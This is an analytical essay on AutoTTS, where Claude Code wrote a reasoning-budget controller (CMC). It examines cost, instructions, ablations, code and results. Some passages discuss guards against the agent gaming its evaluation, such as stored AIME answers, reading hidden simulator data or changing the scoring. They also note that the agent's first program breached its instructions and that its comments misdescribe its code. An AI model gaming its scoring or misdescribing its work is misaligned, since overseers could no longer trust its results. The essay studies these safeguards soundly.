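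Testing controllers live would have used far more tokens. At its higher-token setting, the selected controller averaged 483,400 tokens per AIME24 problem. Running it once on all 30 problems with all four models would take 58 million tokens, so the recordings for the search set used about as many tokens as four such tests. Running the same test 64 times would take 3.7 billion tokens for this controller at this setting alone.

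The reported search cost of $39.9 almost certainly excludes the cost of making the recordings. Neither the paper nor its published summary itemises the figure, but Zheng and colleagues describe making all calls to the Qwen3 models before discovery begins, and they present the $39.9 as the cost of discovery. They also ran two altered versions of the search, which cost $30.9 and $46.4. These versions changed Claude Code's instructions and the history it could read, which gave no reason to record new branches, so the differences in cost most likely reflect how much the agent itself was used.

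The missing amount is probably modest. *From Pareto to Preference* weights tokens by the size of the model that generates them, so the 230 million tokens count as about 99 million from Qwen3-8B. At 40 cents per million, those 99 million would cost about as much as the search itself.

The group may not have made new recordings for AutoTTS. The SC@64 token counts in the AutoTTS paper exactly match those in the Parallel-Probe paper, which would almost never happen with new recordings. The group therefore probably reused the earlier recordings, though it may have copied only the earlier results. Anyone who applies the method to a different model would have to make new recordings and add their cost to the cost of the search.

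## Instructing the agent and running the search

With the recordings already made, Claude Code's five-round search took 160 minutes, or about half an hour per round. Zheng and colleagues estimate that it cost $39.9, or about $8 per round.

### One round of the search

Claude Code works in a folder where one file contains the source code of ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe, some shared functions for counting votes, and an unfinished block named `OptimalController`. The agent may change only this block. A history folder holds the scores and logs of the human-designed rules and has a subfolder for each earlier round.

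At the start of every round, the software resets the code file and gives Claude Code the same written instructions. The round then goes as follows:

1. Claude Code reads the replay and scoring code, the three human-designed rules, and the code, scores and logs from the latest few rounds.
2. It summarises what earlier programs tried and where they failed.
3. It writes a new controller, along with a note on how the controller differs from earlier ones and how it might fail.
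4. The scoring software runs the controller on AIME24 at a range of values of β, the single setting that controls how much it spends.
5. The software saves the code, scores and logs in the history folder for the next round.

After the last round, the researchers kept the program with the highest accuracy on AIME24.

For each decision a controller makes on a question, the logs record the information available to it, what it did and what happened next. A score of zero shows only that an answer was wrong, but the log might also show why. For example, the controller may have stopped because two branches had finished with the same wrong answer while ten others were still running. The instructions require every new controller to use the same log format as the human-designed rules, so that the agent can compare them on the same question.

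The agent may have tested more versions than there were rounds. The instructions encourage Claude Code to try different formulas on the recordings within a round, plot accuracy against tokens, and submit the simplest one that works well. Each trial is another chance to fit the program to the 30 problems of AIME24. *From Pareto to Preference* prevents these extra trials by letting its agent inspect the evidence but not run or score a controller. The agent submits one controller per round to separate software, and it replaces the current best only if its score is strictly higher.

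### Earlier program searches

Researchers had been using language models to search for programs for several years. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a model repeatedly rewrites one function inside a fixed program, and an automatic scorer determines which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, works from a database of earlier programs and their scores. In ADAS, an AI agent writes the code of new agents, drawing on earlier designs. The closest predecessor of AutoTTS is *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026), which gave Claude Code a folder with the code, scores and logs of every earlier attempt. The programs in that search were harnesses, the code around a language model that determines what it stores, looks up and reads.

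*Meta-Harness* mainly increased the amount of evidence available to the agent. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one program produces up to 22,000 tokens of feedback in AlphaEvolve and up to 10 million in their own system. That is too much for a model to read at once, so the agent searches the files and chooses which to open. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

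AutoTTS uses almost the same loop as *Meta-Harness* on a different kind of program. It adds the recordings and β, which limits the kind of program the agent can write. Its search is also much shorter than a typical *Meta-Harness* run, which tests about 60 programs over 20 iterations.

### What the instructions demand

The instructions run to several pages, and most of the demands guard against a particular way for the search to go wrong.

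The most important one is that a controller must compute all its thresholds from β, a number from 0 to 1, using fixed formulas. In the selected controller, for example, the confidence needed before stopping is based on 0.85 + 0.12β. Zheng and colleagues report that controllers written without this restriction tended to have around ten settings that affected one another. Over five rounds, the agent pushed these settings to extremes, such as dropping branches very early, which saved tokens on the search problems but worked poorly as a general rule.

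The formulas must also be monotone, so each threshold can move in only one direction as β rises. A higher β should make the controller open more branches, run them for longer and stop later. Without this rule, accuracy could jump up and down as β changed, and the β with the best score might have done well by chance. But monotone thresholds don't guarantee that token use rises steadily, because the thresholds interact. For instance, opening more branches at the start can produce agreement sooner.

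β leaves one number for the user to set, but the agent still has many to choose. The selected controller derives twelve thresholds from β, and each formula contains two constants, so Claude Code picked 24 numbers. It could still have fitted them to AIME24. The instructions discourage this by asking for simple formulas and as few parameters as possible.

At β = 1, the controller must be slow to accept a new majority and to drop branches. It should be able to use nearly the whole budget when the answer remains unclear. This guards against early, mistaken majorities, as Parallel-Probe's warm-up does. At lower values of β, the savings should come mainly from choosing more carefully which branches to open and extend, rather than from stopping at the first sign of agreement.

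To keep the comparison fair, the instructions tell the agent to treat the limit of 64 branches as a budget the controller may use, and not to win by setting a smaller cap. A controller could look efficient just by never opening more than eight branches, but anyone could impose the same cap on ASC. The selected controller meets this requirement only in part, since its cap falls with β and is 34 branches at β = 0.5.

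The instructions also require a new mechanism and rule out small adjustments to the supplied rules or simple combinations of them. Otherwise, Claude Code could have used the supplied source code to return ASC with a slightly different threshold. This requirement makes the result more interesting as a discovery, but it also narrows the search, because the agent wasn't allowed to submit a retuned ASC even if that were the best controller for these contests.

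The instructions also forbid using correct answers, stored answers or shortcuts specific to one dataset. The answers to AIME24 are public, and a controller that recognised each problem and returned a stored answer would score 100% with almost no tokens. The selected controller's published code contains no such shortcut and returns only answers that its own branches have produced.

Written prohibitions work only if the agent obeys them, and later studies added stronger protection. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write programs that control simulated fluids. They discarded any program that read hidden simulator data or changed the scoring, and they counted abandoned tests against the agent's budget. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that steer simulated robots and vehicles.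 Their agents had no network access, and a separate container (an isolated software environment) graded each finished program under starting conditions the agent had never seen.

### From the first program to the last

Claude Code's first program used few tokens and lost a lot of accuracy. The researchers plotted each round's program at β = 1, the setting where the instructions called for the most caution, so using so few tokens also went against the instructions. In the next round, the agent raised the token budget and recovered most of the accuracy. Later rounds alternated between saving tokens and using more of them to improve accuracy.

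Comments in the selected controller's code describe three predecessors by their initials. All of them calculate confidence from the answers of finished branches, using the same formula as ASC:

- **IBC** stopped as soon as the confidence was high enough. It extended every branch by one interval per round and opened new branches one at a time.
- **SCR** extended the branches that agreed with the leading answer faster than the others. It opened more branches when the confidence stopped rising.
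- **DGCC** added a second confidence check before stopping and paused some branches. The number of new branches depended on the gap between the two leading answers.

The selected program is the Confidence Momentum Controller (CMC). According to its comments, the earlier programs relied on the confidence at a single moment, so they could stop too soon if a few matching answers happened to arrive together. CMC uses a running average instead. The agent could have made this diagnosis from either the logs or the earlier code, and the comments don't cite a particular question where the problem occurred.

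The comments assign CMC's three predecessors to rounds 1, 2 and 3 and describe them as all the earlier proposals, which would make CMC the fourth program. But the project page labels CMC's file as turn 5. Either the agent left out one of its earlier programs or the two sources count differently. If CMC was the fourth program, the researchers discarded a fifth that didn't beat it on AIME24.

The project page illustrates the search with the geometry problem whose correct answer is 104, and describes Claude Code as reading the log for this problem and rewriting its controller in response. But the problem comes from AIME25, a held-out contest, so if the description were literally true, the agent would have learned from a test problem. Zheng and colleagues state on the same page that the search used only AIME24 recordings. They most likely ran the five finished programs on this problem afterwards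 to make the illustration. Anyone could check this by looking for AIME25 files in the history that the agent received.

### Removing β and the logs

To measure what β and the logs contribute, the researchers reran the search without each in turn. One version let the controller have any number of independent settings, and the other removed the logs from the history. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting programs, averaged over the four Qwen3 models, with CMC at β = 1 in the first row. The token counts are averages over all three contests.

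| Search | AIME24 (search set) | AIME25 | HMMT25 | Average | Tokens per problem | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.2% | 57.6% | 36.5% | 53.1% | 575,500 | $39.9 |
| Without β | 60.7% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 49.0% | 93,300 | $46.4 |
| Without logs | 64.0% | 56.7% | 34.1% | 51.6% | 824,300 | $30.9 |

The researchers attribute the lower accuracy without β to overfitting. They say the agent found thresholds for stopping and dropping branches that happened to work well on AIME24 but failed on other problems. They describe the fall from 53.1% to 49.0% as a loss on held-out contests, but both averages include AIME24.

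The results for each contest don't fit this explanation well. An overfitted program should roughly match the full method on AIME24 and do clearly worse on the two held-out contests. The program without β lost 4.5 points on AIME24, 3.2 on AIME25 and 4.6 on HMMT25, so its average loss was slightly smaller on the held-out contests than on AIME24. As a share of the full method's score, the loss was 7% on AIME24, 6% on AIME25 and 13% on HMMT25. Only the HMMT25 figure suggests overfitting, and scores on that contest are already low.

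A simpler explanation is that the program used too few tokens everywhere, about a sixth of the full method's total on each contest. An average finished branch in these recordings is about 16,300 tokens long, so the program without β used the equivalent of fewer than six finished branches per problem, compared with about 35 for CMC. The AIME24 scores already showed the loss of accuracy, but the agent didn't correct it within five rounds.

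The two programs used such different budgets that the ablation can't show which of them uses tokens better, but CMC's results at β = 0.5 allow a rough estimate. At that setting, CMC averaged 51.4% over the same models and contests, using 308,500 tokens. That is 1.7 points less than at β = 1, with just over half the tokens. If its accuracy kept falling at the same rate with each halving of the budget, CMC would score about 48% at 93,300 tokens, compared with 49.0% for the program without β.

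This estimate extends a line through only two points, so it doesn't show that the program without β is better. But it does mean the drop from 53.1% to 49.0% isn't evidence that the program uses its tokens badly. A direct comparison would be easy, because CMC opens only about four branches when β is close to zero and so can run on a budget this small.

β may still help the search in another way. The demand for caution at β = 1 depends on having a β, as does the demand that the controller be able to use nearly the full budget. Removing β probably removed or weakened both, leaving the agent with less reason to write a program that spends enough. On this reading, β helped because it came with an instruction to cover the expensive end of the range, and a plain minimum budget might have done the same.

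The evidence that the logs help is stronger. The program found without them was less accurate on all three contests and used 43% more tokens, so a smaller budget can't explain its lower accuracy. It was barely more accurate than a full vote (51.6% compared with 51.3% for SC@64), though it used about a fifth fewer tokens.

*Meta-Harness* contains a similar test on text classification. When the agent could see earlier code and scores but no logs, the median accuracy of its programs was 34.6% and the best reached 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model hardly changed the median and lowered the best result to 38.7%. With the full logs, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. The summaries apparently left out details the agent needed to find the cause of a failure.

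Logs make a search more expensive because the agent has to read them. In AutoTTS, the search with logs cost $9 more than the one without. An agent can read far more than it writes. In a run by Garnier and colleagues on one fluid-control problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 62,000 tokens, while the software fed a total of 19 million tokens of stored context back to it. The whole run cost $12.68.

The AutoTTS ablation gives one program and one search cost for each version, with no range across repeated searches, so each version appears to have run only once. Replaying each problem 64 times can't average out chance differences in which controller the agent writes. The first program in the main search also used little compute and was inaccurate, but the agent corrected this later. If the ablation were repeated, the agent might recover in the same way without β, or fail to recover with it.

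### Repeated searches and other agents

*ControlHarbor* gives an idea of how much repeated attempts can differ. Wei and colleagues ran three Claude models in Claude Code, two on all 44 tasks and the third on half of them, with three sessions per task for almost every model and task. Each session lasted up to an hour and produced one program, usually starting from a file that did nothing. Of the 330 sessions, 215 passed.

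Success depended heavily on the task. Agents nearly always solved textbook problems, such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, and they chose the same standard method each time. The harder tasks included matching controllers trained by reinforcement learning on three simulated walking or hopping robots. Agents succeeded in one of nine sessions on the one-legged hopper, and in three of nine on each of the other two robots, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Their method on these robots also varied between sessions. Someone who ran only one session could therefore have concluded either that agents can do the task or that they can't.

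CMC is a single success, so it shows that Claude Code can produce such a program, but not how often. A second search might also find a quite different algorithm with a similar score.

Many of the failures in *ControlHarbor* looked like successes to the agent. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the program met the usual 90% target in its last test on the five visible starting conditions but then failed on the 40 hidden ones. A program that passes all five visible tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, compared with 7% for one that passes 40 out of 40. AutoTTS is less exposed to this problem because it scores each program on 30 problems with four models.

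Agents did better when they could build on an earlier program. When the humanoid had to cover at least 8 metres, four of nine sessions succeeded starting from nothing, and seven of eight succeeded starting from a program that had passed an easier version of the task. On a faster, 15-metre version, two of ten sessions succeeded from nothing and seven of nine from an earlier program. This supports AutoTTS's decision to give Claude Code its earlier programs.

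*From Pareto to Preference* reuses controllers across searches. Because a full search for each new user would be expensive, the agent starts from a controller written for a user with similar requirements for accuracy, waiting time and cost. It also reads a guide that another agent compiled from earlier searches. For the same number of controllers tested, this method found better ones than searching from scratch, and took less time and money.

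Garnier and colleagues are more optimistic about repeated runs. They report that searches on the same fluid-control problem consistently ended with similar programs, though they give no success rates. The difference may be due to time, since their agents had as many simulation steps as the reinforcement-learning methods they competed with, while the *ControlHarbor* sessions ended after an hour.

Their study also shows that the choice of agent matters a lot. They gave four agents the same instructions and simulation budget on seven problems. On their scale, 0 is the starting level of the reinforcement-learning methods and 1 is the best result any of them reached.

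| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.13 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 0.98 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.88 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 |

Agent-written programs beat reinforcement learning on average when Codex writes them but fall far short when Gemini does, so the study's conclusion would depend on the choice of agent. Opus 4.7 cost more than Codex, at $12.79 per problem across all the benchmarks compared with $11.90, but didn't produce better results.

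The two Claude entries used the same coding tool, so "Claude Code" alone doesn't fully identify an agent. Anyone repeating the search would also need to know which Claude model ran inside it, and the AutoTTS project page doesn't name the model. *Meta-Harness*, published two months earlier, specifies Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

Collecting more evidence would be cheap, because new searches can reuse the same recordings. At the reported prices, running the full search and both ablations ten times each would cost about $1,170.

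## Reading the algorithm the agent wrote

The Confidence Momentum Controller (CMC) is a Python program of a few hundred lines, many of them comments and logging. Zheng and colleagues print the code in an appendix and highlight four mechanisms: trend-based stopping, coupled width–depth control, alignment-aware depth allocation and conservative branch abandonment. The code shows when each mechanism takes effect, and the first two do less than their names suggest.

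### One question from start to finish

CMC opens a few branches and writes one 500-token interval of each. After that it works in rounds:

1. Collect the answers of all finished branches and find the most common one, the leader. Calculate the confidence in the leader with ASC's formula. If no branch has finished, the confidence is 0.
2. Update a running average of the confidence.
3. Drop unfinished branches whose answers have disagreed with the leader for many rounds in a row, but keep at least two unfinished branches.
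4. Write one more interval of each remaining branch, or two or three if its latest answer matches the leader.
5. Recalculate the confidence, in case a branch has just finished, and update the running average again.
6. Stop and return the leader if the average is high enough and isn't falling.
7. If no unfinished branches remain, return the leader anyway.
8. Open new branches if the average has stopped rising and the cap allows it.

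Conservative branch abandonment is step 3, alignment-aware depth allocation is step 4, trend-based stopping is step 6 and coupled width–depth control is step 8. CMC doesn't stop on confidence, drop branches or give extra intervals until a warm-up has passed, but it can open new branches from halfway through the warm-up.

The twelve thresholds all come from β:

| Threshold | Formula | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
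|---|---|---|---|
| First branches | 2 + 6β | 5 | 8 |
| Branch cap | 4 + 60β | 34 | 64 |
| New branches per widening | 1 + 3β | 2 | 4 |
| Warm-up rounds | 2 + 8β | 6 | 10 |
| Confidence needed to stop | 0.85 + 0.12β | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Finished branches needed to stop | 2 + 3β | 4 | 5 |
| Smoothing weight of the newest confidence | 0.70 − 0.40β | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rounds in the window for measuring the trend | 2 + 6β | 5 | 8 |
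| Largest fall that still allows stopping | 0.04 − 0.03β | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Largest rise that counts as stagnation | 0.04 − 0.03β | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Intervals per round for an agreeing branch | 1 + 2β | 2 | 3 |
| Rounds of disagreement before dropping | 3 + 9β | 8 | 12 |

Anyone who rewrites CMC in another language should check the rounding. At β = 0.5, the formula for new branches gives 2.5, which Python rounds to the nearest even number, 2. Many other languages would round it to 3, which would make the controller widen 50% faster.

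### The stopping rule

The running average is an exponential moving average, a standard way of smoothing a noisy series. With smoothing weight α, each update is

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × current confidence.

The average starts at 0. If the confidence jumps from 0 to a value c and stays there, the average after n updates is c × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

If four branches finish in the same round with the same answer at β = 0.5, the confidence is 0.969. The average is 0.908 after four updates, just below the required 0.91, and 0.938 after the fifth. At β = 1, five matching answers give a confidence of 0.984. The average is 0.965 after eleven updates and exceeds the required 0.97 after the twelfth. CMC updates the average twice a round but tests it only once, so at β = 0.5 it stops two rounds after the answers arrive, and at β = 1 it stops six rounds after.

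The delay is usually shorter, because branches rarely all finish together. If one agreeing answer arrives every two rounds, the average has time to rise. At β = 0.5, it is 0.951 when the fourth answer arrives, and CMC stops at once. At β = 1, it is 0.963 when the fifth arrives, and CMC stops one round later. Smoothing therefore matters mainly when several answers arrive close together.

CMC's thresholds are close to ASC's. Once a rival has one vote, the leader needs six votes under ASC. To exceed CMC's confidence threshold, it needs five at β = 0.5 and seven at β = 1. The minimum number of finished branches matters at β = 0.5, where three unanimous answers would otherwise be enough. At β = 1 it has no effect, because four unanimous answers give a confidence of 0.969, below the 0.97 threshold.

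Zheng and colleagues say the rule requires both a high average and a trend that isn't negative, but the code tolerates a small fall. More importantly, the trend test should almost never make a difference. If the average is above the threshold but falling, it must have been higher a few rounds earlier, and CMC would have stopped then.

The exception is an average that rose before CMC was allowed to stop. Having too few finished branches can't cause this at β = 1, because the confidence from four answers never reaches the threshold. At β = 0.5, three answers can raise the average only slightly above 0.91, which leaves almost no room for the required fall. The remaining possibility is that several branches finish in the first part of the warm-up, within about 3,000 tokens, and agree before later ones disagree. This must be very rare, because the average branch in these contests is about 16,000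 tokens long. In practice, trend-based stopping means waiting for a smoothed confidence to pass a threshold.

### How agreeing branches get ahead

CMC measures agreement only against the answers of finished branches, while Parallel-Probe uses all current answers. CMC also reads the answers of unfinished branches, but only to decide which branches to extend or drop. This avoids relying on early answers, but it means that all the other branches can be measured against a single finished one.

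At β = 1, a branch that agrees with the leader grows by 1,500 tokens a round and one that disagrees grows by 500. If each has 6,000 tokens left to write, the agreeing branch finishes in four rounds. The other would need twelve, but CMC drops it at the start of the twelfth, so its answer never enters the vote unless the leader changes, the branch changes its answer, or CMC has to keep it as one of the last two.

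If the leader is right, this saves tokens, because CMC quickly confirms the answer and stops generating the rest. If the first branch to finish is wrong, the rule favours other branches with the same wrong answer, so they finish sooner and their votes raise the confidence while branches that disagree are still being written. The leader can still be overtaken, because even a branch that disagrees continues to grow for up to eleven rounds at β = 1, or seven at β = 0.5.

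This also makes the confidence less meaningful. ASC's formula treats the finished answers as independent random draws from everything the model might answer, which holds in ASC because it finishes every branch it starts. In CMC, a branch's chance of finishing in time depends on whether it agrees with the leader, so a confidence of 0.97 no longer means a 97% probability that the leader is the model's most common answer. The number may still work well as a threshold, but this would need to be tested.

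### Whether the width adapts

Zheng and colleagues describe coupled width–depth control as a feedback loop. When confidence rises strongly, CMC stops opening branches and lets the existing ones grow. When confidence stalls or falls, it opens more.

The loop has no information to work with until a branch finishes. The confidence is 0 until then, so the average doesn't change, and CMC treats an average that doesn't change as stagnation. It therefore opens new branches in every round, however easy the question is. If no branch finishes first, the schedule is fixed:

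| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First round in which CMC widens | 4 | 6 |
| Round in which it reaches the cap | 18 | 19 |
| Length of the oldest branches by then | 9,500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Total tokens written by then | 167,000 | 290,000 |

This can use many tokens on an easy question. Suppose that at β = 0.5, four of the first five branches finish in round 23 with the same answer, after 12,000 tokens each. By then CMC has opened all 34 branches and written 252,000 tokens, of which the four finished branches account for 48,000. ASC would have stopped after those four branches alone.

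The feedback starts to work once a branch finishes. One finished branch gives a confidence of 0.75, and the average climbs towards it over the following rounds. At β = 0.5, this stops the widening for six rounds if no other branch finishes in the meantime. At β = 1, the pause lasts 13 rounds because the smoothing is slower and the trend window is longer. So a branch that finishes before the cap can keep the width down for a while.

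Another limit is that CMC checks whether any unfinished branches remain before it considers opening more. If all its open branches finish during a pause and split three to two, it returns the answer with three votes, even with most of its allowance unused. The agent's instructions called for spending close to the full budget on unclear questions when β is 1, but the code doesn't do so in this situation. The situation should be uncommon on long contest problems, but it could matter on tasks with short answers.

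Judging by the published token counts, CMC usually seems to open about as many branches as its cap allows. On the two held-out contests combined, it uses 1.86 to 1.89 times as many tokens at β = 1 as at β = 0.5 for each of the four models, and the cap is 1.88 times as high (64 branches versus 34). Tokens per permitted branch are therefore nearly the same at both settings, at about 10,100 for Qwen3-1.7B and 11,100 for Qwen3-8B.

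As expected, the ratio is also lower when branches finish sooner, because CMC then has more chance to pause or stop before it reaches the cap. On HMMT25, the hardest of the three contests, the ratio is 1.88 or 1.89 for every model. On AIME24, which is easier for the three larger models, it is 1.80 to 1.83 for those three. On GPQA-Diamond, where an average finished branch is only about 8,000 tokens long, it is 1.79.

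This is an inference from the code and the averages. At β = 1, CMC also opens branches at a different pace and requires more agreement before it stops, and these changes could produce a similar ratio without most questions reaching the cap. The execution logs would settle this. They record the number of branches opened and finished in each round, so they would show how often CMC reached 34 or 64 branches, and how often it did so before any branch had finished.

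CMC's token use depends much less than ASC's on how easily the branches agree across models and contests. In the twelve pairings of a model and a contest, CMC at β = 1 used between 48% and 60% of the tokens of SC@64, while ASC used between 20% and 80%. These are averages over 30 problems, so CMC may adapt more from one problem to the next than they show.

The cap also accounts for part of CMC's best-known result, the reduction of about 69.5% in tokens at β = 0.5. A vote over 34 finished branches instead of 64 would use 47% fewer tokens. If CMC opens all 34, the rest of the reduction comes from leaving many of them unfinished.

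### Comments that don't match the code

CMC extends its longest-running branches first, an order the agent's comments describe as a priority. The order doesn't affect how many intervals each branch gets, because CMC fixes the leader before the loop begins and then extends every active branch by its one, two or three intervals. At most, the order could break a tie between two answers that finish in the same round.

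The agent corrects itself in the comments on the smoothing weight. It first gives a formula in which the weight rises with β, from 0.3 to 0.8. A few lines later, it notes that a higher weight makes the average react faster, when the aim was to make it slower at high β, and replaces the formula with the one the code uses. But it left in an earlier line that describes the weight as rising. In a controller built from that line, five unanimous answers at β = 1 would pass the threshold after three updates instead of twelve.

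The program has another error. According to its comments, a high β should make CMC open new branches even while confidence is growing moderately. The code widens when the rise in the average is at or below a threshold, so the threshold should increase with β. Instead, it falls from 0.04 at β = 0 to 0.01 at β = 1, which breaks the rule in the instructions that a higher β must make the controller widen more readily. The effect is small, since a threshold of 0.04 at β = 1 would only shorten the pause after a first finished branch from 13 rounds to 11.

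These errors don't invalidate the measured results, because Zheng and colleagues tested the code itself, not the comments' description of it. But they are a reason to trust the agent's explanations of its own design less. The comments describe CMC as a remedy for brief spikes in confidence, but Zheng and colleagues don't report testing CMC with the running average, or any other mechanism, switched off.

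### A preference for short branches

CMC's vote favors short branches, although no line of the code refers to their length. Most branches grow at the same speed, so the ones that finish first are usually the shortest. CMC often stops while other branches are still unfinished, and it leaves those out of the vote. The staggered start strengthens the effect, because a branch that CMC opens in round 18 begins 9,000 tokens behind the first ones and will be counted only if it is very short or the run goes on for a long time.

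This may explain why CMC can be more accurate than a full vote. ASC and ESC almost always match the full vote's accuracy, but CMC's accuracy differs more. With Qwen3-1.7B at β = 1, CMC scored 40.6% on the held-out contests, compared with 34.3% for the full vote. A rule that just used less compute to predict the full vote's winner couldn't gain six points, so CMC must be changing which answers win.

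Short attempts at a question are more often correct. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 answers per question with several reasoning models and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest. They left out answers whose reasoning didn't finish within 32,768 tokens. The two smallest models are closest in size to those in AutoTTS. On the same three contests, Nemotron Nano, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 55.6% accuracy with its shortest answers, 47.5% with random ones and 32.2% with its longest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 57.8%, 41.7% and 22.2%.

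The advantage of short answers appears when comparing attempts at the same question, so it doesn't mean that models should think less about hard questions. Hassid and colleagues found that the hardest third of questions took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as the easiest. Correct attempts also contained fewer signs of backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggests that many attempts are long because the model took a wrong approach and kept searching.

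A calculation shows how length can carry this information. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *First Finish Search*, assume that the lengths of correct and incorrect branches follow two normal distributions. If the spread σ is the same for both, the odds that a branch of length x is correct are

odds = (share correct ÷ share incorrect) × exp[(μ₂ − μ₁)(μ₁ + μ₂ − 2x) ÷ 2σ²],

where μ₁ is the average length of correct branches and μ₂ that of incorrect ones. Take a question that a model gets right half the time, with averages of 14,000 and 18,000 tokens and a spread of 5,000. A branch of 8,000 tokens is then correct with a probability of 78%, one of 16,000 with 50% and one of 24,000 with 22%. If correct and incorrect branches had the same average length, length would tell a controller nothing, and if correct ones were longer, choosing the first to finish would do harm.

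Both cases occur. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites an earlier result that longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems for which a model gave both right and wrong answers. The pattern did not hold for the other 28%. Similarly, Hassid and colleagues found that on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond questions, correct answers were no shorter than incorrect ones for any of the four larger models.

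This is why taking only the first answer is risky. Agarwal and colleagues' method starts several attempts and returns the first to finish. With four attempts by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, it scored lower than a majority vote on all three AIME test sets, by as much as ten points on one. With another model, it beat the vote by about two points on AIME24 but lost by 13 on the second AIME paper of 2025. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar limit for rules that discard long reasoning after it has finished. A cut-off at 10,000 to 12,000 words worked well, but much stricter ones quickly became harmful.

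Hassid and colleagues propose short-m@k, a rule that starts k branches together, stops all of them when m have finished, and takes a majority vote among those m. Ties go to the answer from the shortest branch. With m set to 3 and k up to 10, it beat an ordinary majority vote at every token budget they tested. For the largest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the gain was about four percentage points at 100,000 tokens per question. Higher values of m gave similar results, and slightly better ones at large budgets.

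CMC at β = 0.5 resembles short-m@k with k at 34 and m at 4 or more. Unlike short-m@k, it opens its branches in stages, gives extra intervals to the ones that agree, and raises m when the finished answers conflict. AutoTTS doesn't compare CMC with short-m@k, although Hassid and colleagues published it a year earlier. The omission matters because comparing CMC with the four methods AutoTTS does include can't test this explanation. SC@64, ASC and ESC count every branch they start, whatever its length, and Parallel-Probe gives finished branches no special weight.

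The test would need no new model output because the AutoTTS recordings contain everything short-m@k uses. The rule is also only a few lines long. If short-m@k matched CMC's accuracy for the same number of tokens, the gains would come mostly from the short branches, and the running average, the trend and the extra intervals would add little. If CMC did better, that would be the first direct evidence that its more complex design helps.

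Newer work makes the comparison more demanding. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (October 2026) keeps all the branches but weights each branch's vote according to its length. It reports better results than every method it was compared with, including others that favour short answers. The paper appeared too late for Zheng and colleagues to include, but its method could also run on their recordings.

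### Whether people could have found this design

Zheng and colleagues argue that manual intuition would be unlikely to coordinate the four mechanisms this well. VentureBeat went a little further, describing rules that a human engineer "would likely never hand-code". The individual ideas are weak evidence for this claim, because people had already published or requested most of them.

Parallel-Probe, whose source code Claude Code could read, already drops branches that keep disagreeing with the majority and waits for a majority that lasts. CMC's limits of 8 and 12 rounds of disagreement match the shortest and longest limits that Parallel-Probe's designers tested. In the Parallel-Probe paper, Zheng and colleagues also say that a controller should control width and depth together and choose between them according to how difficult the question turns out to be.

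The agent's instructions also included general requests for each of the four mechanisms. Besides caution about new majorities and early dropping, they required decisions on when to widen and when to deepen to depend on the current state, and specified that extending all active branches equally would not be enough. The agent had to turn these requests into working rules. Some of them are new, since none of the four human-designed algorithms gives extra intervals to branches that agree with the leader or opens more branches because confidence has stopped rising.

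The stronger version of the claim is about the combination, which has twelve linked thresholds and 24 constants. A person would probably not have written exactly this program, but that is true of almost any program with so many constants, so it is little evidence that a person couldn't have written an equally good one. The code is also less coordinated than the authors suggest. One of the two conditions for stopping hardly ever applies, one threshold moves in the wrong direction, and the feedback between width and depth begins only after the first branch has finished.

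An engineer could write a much simpler controller that opens branches on a fixed schedule up to a cap and stops when enough early finishers agree, keeping only the parts that seem to matter. Running it on the recordings, alongside versions of CMC that each lack one mechanism, would show how much CMC's complexity contributes. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Claude Code combined known ideas with a few new ones into a working program in less than three hours.

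## Comparing it with the human-designed rules

Zheng and colleagues ran CMC and the four human-designed rules on the two held-out contests, AIME25 and HMMT25. The table gives each rule's accuracy with each of the four Qwen3 models, averaged over the two contests, and then its average over the models. Zheng and colleagues report only two of these overall averages, 45.2% for SC@64 and 45.3% for CMC at β = 0.5. The averages marked with an asterisk are computed from their results for each model and contest.

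| Rule | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 23.5% | 34.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 1,083,000* |
| ASC | 23.5% | 34.3% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 45.2%* | 507,000* |
| ESC | 23.5% | 34.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 45.2%* | 920,000* |
| Parallel-Probe | 24.1% | 33.7% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 45.0%* | 811,000* |
| CMC, β = 0.5 | 21.8% | 38.6% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 45.3% | 331,000* |
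| CMC, β = 1 | 24.6% | 40.6% | 60.5% | 62.7% | 47.0%* | 622,000* |

The paper lists 23.2% for the first three rules with the smallest model, which is probably a misprint for 23.5%. The two contest scores, 28.9% and 18.1%, average 23.5%, and the overall 45.2% for SC@64 is correct only with that figure.

### The saving depends on the rival

At β = 0.5, CMC used about 69.5% fewer tokens than SC@64 on average across the four models, with nearly the same average accuracy. The savings ranged from 68.3% with Qwen3-8B to 72.2% with Qwen3-0.6B. VentureBeat's *Researchers automated LLM reasoning strategy design and cut token usage by 69.5%* led with the average but wrongly called it a reduction of "up to 69.5%".

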